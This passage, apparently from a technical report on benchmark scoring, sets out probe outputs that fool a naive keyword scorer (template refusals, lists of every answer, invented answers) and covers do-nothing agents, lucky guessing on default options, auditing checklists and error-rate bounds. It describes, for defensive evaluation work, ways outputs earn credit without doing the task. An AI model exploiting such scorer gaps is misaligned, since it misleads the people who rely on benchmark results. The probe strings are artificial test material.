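- B: "Was the old bridge made of wood or stone?" (Stone.)
- C: "Who designed the old bridge?" (The documents don't say.)

The naive rule gives credit if "no", "stone" or "not stated", respectively, occurs anywhere in the output as a whole word or phrase.

| Probe | Question | Output | Deserves credit? | Naive rule | New scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
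| Empty string | A | (empty) | No | 0 | 0, unparseable |
| Template refusal | A | No relevant records found. | No | 1 | 0, abstention |
| Template on the answer line | A | ANSWER: No relevant records found | No | 1 | 0, abstention |
| Repeated question | B | Was the old bridge made of wood or stone? | No | 1 | 0, unparseable |
| All the keywords | B | ANSWER: wood, stone | No | 1 | 0, unparseable |
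| Reversed reference | A | There is no doubt they rebuilt it. ANSWER: yes | No | 1 | 0, answer |
| Invented answer | C | The fee is not stated. ANSWER: John Hale | No | 1 | 0, answer |
| Correct abstention | C | ANSWER: not stated | Yes | 1 | 1, abstention |
| Correct paraphrase | A | The town left it in ruins. ANSWER: no | Yes | 1 | 1, answer |
| Paraphrase, no answer line | A | The town left it in ruins. | Yes | 0 | 0, unparseable |
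| Plain answer, no answer line | A | No, the town never rebuilt it. | Yes | 1 | 0, unparseable |

The naive rule credits six of the seven outputs that don't deserve it, while the new scorer credits none of them. However, the new scorer rejects two of the four correct outputs, and the naive rule rejects only one. In the last row, the new scorer rejects a correct answer that the naive rule accepted.

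A program can generate most of these probes for every item. Six probes on a 400-item benchmark require 2,400 scores, which a rule-based scorer can produce in seconds, so designers have little reason not to repeat the test whenever the data or the scorer changes. They should break down the results by category, since a fault may affect only one.

The correct paraphrases take more work, and designers tend to neglect them. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which agents carry out errands across simulated services such as email, calendars and chat. Before release, the researchers made sure that every reference solution passed the scorer. Reviewers still found correct work that the scorer rejected. One check rejected a message postponing a software deployment because it contained the words "deploy tonight". In two other cases, a model judge read only the agent's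 closing message and missed a correct answer given earlier in the conversation.

A reference solution is a weak test of this kind because its author and the scorer's author usually have the same wording in mind. Someone who hasn't seen the rule should write the paraphrases, and a few of them should contain forbidden words in a harmless sense, as the deployment message did.

Designers can also find scoring errors by running two different scorers on the same outputs and reading the cases where they disagree. MultiVerse has both programmed checks and a model judge for changes to its databases. Of 19,850 attempts, the checks rejected 561 that the judge accepted, and the judge rejected 998 that the checks accepted. From a sample reviewed by a language model, Yang and colleagues estimated that about 415 of these rejections by the checks and 523 by the judge were wrong. They then loosened the faulty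 checks and rescored the saved results. This method can't find an error that both scorers make.

### How many probes are enough?

Suppose a scorer gives no credit to any of $n$ wrong outputs. Its false-credit rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no false credit is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

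$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Wrong outputs tried, none credited | Exact bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

(This is a one-sided bound. The Wilson interval described earlier is two-sided, and its upper end is about 3.8/n in this case.)

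If 300 trials produce no false credit, false credit is unlikely to add more than one percentage point to a system's score. The same calculation works for false denials if the trials use correct outputs.

The bound is valid only if the trials are independent and the wrong outputs are a random sample of those the benchmark will score, such as real mistakes from several systems in a pilot run. Probes generated from a template aren't independent, and running one refusal on 300 items tests only that wording. They are still worth running, because if even one wrongly receives credit, the scoring rule has a fault.

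The bound is also much looser for a single category. If only 20 of the 300 outputs come from negation questions, the false-credit rate on those questions could be as high as 14%. If the test finds a false credit, the designer should repair the rule and test it on new outputs, since the repaired rule will already handle the old ones.

### What should a do-nothing agent score?

Yang and colleagues tested an agent that gives one fixed, uninformative reply and never uses a tool. It succeeded on 0 of 397 tasks, though the rest of the paper counts 396 tasks in this set. The zero is exact for that agent on those tasks. If the tasks are treated as a sample of those the same process might produce, the upper bound on the agent's success rate is about 0.75%.

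An agent is much less able to pass by doing nothing in MultiVerse than in τ-bench, where a do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks. Every reference solution in MultiVerse uses at least three different tools across at least two services, and an attempt must pass every check that applies to the task. When a request requires information but no change to the data, a judge compares the agent's final message with a reference reply.

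Even if an agent that does nothing scores zero, a benchmark can still reward guessing. In one group of MultiVerse tasks, the agent needs a detail that only the user knows, such as which of several playlists to use, and is supposed to ask for it. Agents ended 5,311 attempts at these tasks without getting a reply from the user, and 248 of those attempts (4.7%) passed. In 169 of the 248, the agent picked one of the visible options and it happened to match the recorded answer. On the playlist task, the agent picked the same title in all 45 successful attempts.

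All 45 would have failed if the other playlist had been recorded as the user's choice. A designer can find such items by running an agent that always takes the obvious default, in addition to one that does nothing.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned requirements like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers the design of tasks, the marking of outcomes and the reporting of results. These are the items closest to keyword rules and agents that do no work:

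| Item | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| O.a.1 | Accept wording equivalent to the reference | Rejecting "2 p.m." when the reference is "14:00" |
| O.a.2 | Tolerate harmless extra words | Rejecting "It is Paris" |
| O.b.1 | Handle negation | Accepting "not Paris" |
| O.b.2 | Resist lists of every possible answer | Accepting the numbers 0 to 999 |
| O.b.3 | Use references too complex to guess | Requiring only the text "4" |
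| O.g.3 | Require final states that trivial changes can't produce | Passing an agent that leaves the database alone |
| O.h.1 | State the required answer format | Searching for "Answer:" without telling the model |
| O.h.2 | Make success by random guessing unlikely | Using only yes/no items |
| R.13 | Report the result of a trivial agent | Publishing no null baseline |

A scoring rule should accept a correct answer surrounded by extra words but reject a list that includes wrong answers. These requirements conflict because a rule that ignores all extra words will also ignore the wrong answers in a list. Designers can satisfy both by requiring the final answer on a fixed line and scoring only that line, so the system can write anything before it.

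Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten well-known agent benchmarks and found flaws in how seven of them marked outcomes. They credited only GAIA with reporting a trivial agent, a search engine. Yang and colleagues later checked six benchmarks, including their own, MultiVerse, against the first four items in the table and found 20 of the 24 entries unmet. MultiVerse failed on equivalent wording, extra words and negation, but it was the only one of the six to report a trivial-agent baseline.

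The two assessments aren't directly comparable. Yang and colleagues marked an item as unmet if they found a single failure in a benchmark's outputs or scorer, while the earlier assessment was based mostly on the published design. Reviewing a design can miss flaws in the benchmark. The 2025 assessment found no vulnerabilities in MLE-bench's implementation, but Wang and colleagues later found the crash flaw described earlier. The checklist is most useful for deciding which tests to run.

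### How AILuminate records scorer risks

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry benchmark, developed by the MLCommons association, that measures how well chatbots resist harmful requests. A group of specialised models marks the replies, and people check a small share of them. An appendix lists more than 50 ways the benchmark could mislead its users, along with possible remedies for each, marked Y or N for whether version 1.0 adopted them.

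Nine entries in the list concern the scorer. Separate entries cover rejecting acceptable replies too often and accepting unacceptable ones too often. Another is that some systems may draw more scoring errors than others, which would keep the scorer's bias from cancelling out in a comparison. The list also covers scorers that work on the systems used to develop them but fail on new ones, for which the suggested remedy is to check a representative sample of every new system's replies.

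It is especially useful that the designers listed what they chose not to do. According to the list, they didn't have people review every reply the scorer rejected, which could have reduced wrongful rejections. They relied instead on having observed a low error rate. That entry would be more informative if it gave the rate and the number of replies it was based on.

According to the same list, version 1.0 also lacks a random-performance level, which would help readers interpret a grade. An always-refuse baseline would help even more. The benchmark's rules forbid developers to tune a system to refuse selectively on the test's topics, but readers can't tell from the rules what such a system would score. In a separate pilot with images, the researchers found that some models looked "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the request.

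A small team could keep the same kind of record in a spreadsheet. An entry for this report's main example might list the risk (a template refusal contains a keyword), the test (scoring the system's own error messages on all 400 items), the result and the scorer version.

### What to publish

Readers can check a score for themselves if the designers publish the following with it:

- The score and number of items for each category, with answerable and unanswerable items separate.
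- The numbers of answers, abstentions and unparseable replies in each category, and how many of each earned credit.
- The score of every null response in the test suite, including the system's own refusal template.
- The scorer's false-credit and false-denial rates against human marks, with the number of outputs behind each and a separate figure for each system.
- The raw outputs, the code and version of the scorer and, if there is a model judge, its exact version and prompt.

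The counts should leave out runs that failed for reasons unrelated to the system being tested. MultiVerse repeats an attempt if the model provider's service or the scorer fails, and does not score the interrupted attempt. It counts refusals, malformed output and unreadable tool calls as failures by the agent.

A single overall error rate is not enough, as a worked example by Zhu and colleagues shows. In BIRD, a test of writing database queries, 11.65% of the reference queries they considered were wrong. They assumed that every mark, pass or fail, had that chance of being wrong. This lowered the top system's score from 74.9% to about 69%, with an interval of 66.8% to 71.4%, and meant its true rank could be anywhere from 1st to 13th.

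Suppose instead that 11.65% is both the false-credit rate $\alpha$ and the false-denial rate $\beta$ as defined earlier. Solving the earlier formula for the true share of correct answers gives

$$\theta = \frac{S-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta} = \frac{0.749-0.1165}{1-0.233} \approx 0.825$$

The same published error rate can therefore imply a true score of 69% or 82%, depending on its denominator. Reporting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately removes this ambiguity.

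Publishing raw outputs and scorer code lets other people repeat the scoring. Sediqin and colleagues needed both to re-run the graders of a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam on agents' saved work, and some runs recorded as passes scored zero. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes cleared all of the researchers' four checks. The other 65 were not all scoring errors, because a pass also failed the checks if the agent's result changed between repeated runs or if the grader couldn't be re-run on the saved files.

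### What the safeguards cost

A strict format penalises correct answers that break it. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis in which unstated assumptions about format lowered scores by 5.3%. Stating the format doesn't solve the problem for every model, as the much larger losses in the 36-model comparison show. Zhu and colleagues count a failure to follow a stated format as a real failure, which makes sense if other software has to read the output but less sense for a test of medical knowledge.

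One compromise is to publish two scores, one strict and one calculated after a model has extracted answers from the unparseable replies without seeing the reference answers. If the strict score on answerable questions is 60% and 8% of the replies to them were unparseable, extraction could raise the score to at most 68%. It would not help with correct answers that the scorer parsed but failed to match, such as those with a spelling missing from the list of accepted answers, so designers also need to review that list.

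The scorer also handles hedged answers badly. It can't parse "ANSWER: probably no", although many people would accept that answer. It scores a response with the warning "The notes don't say" before "ANSWER: yes" the same as one without the warning. To capture the difference, designers can add a separate line for confidence or a label for hedges like the one Khoeurn and colleagues used, but this adds another boundary where the scorer can make mistakes.

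Human audits are slow and usually small. About 300 people wrote MultiVerse's tasks and a team of about 60 checked them, yet the audit of its judges used only 200 attempts. These are the results for the majority vote of each judge:

| What the judge checks | Agreement with people | Wrong outputs passed | Right outputs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the databases | 97.5% | 5 of 86 | 0 of 114 |
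| The final message | 92.0% | 6 of 38 | 2 of 62 |
| Following instructions | 100% | 0 of 47 | 0 of 53 |

For final messages, the false-credit rate was 16% (95% interval 7% to 30%), even though overall agreement was 92%. For instructions, the result was perfect, but the true false-credit rate could still be as high as about 6%. The errors affected the overall results less than these rates suggest, because an attempt has to pass several checks to succeed. Correcting them changed the overall result for 8 of the 200 attempts and lowered the success rate from 44% to 42%.

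The audit took place before the researchers added two of the 12 models. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest average score, so the benchmark has no human-checked error rates for its leading model.
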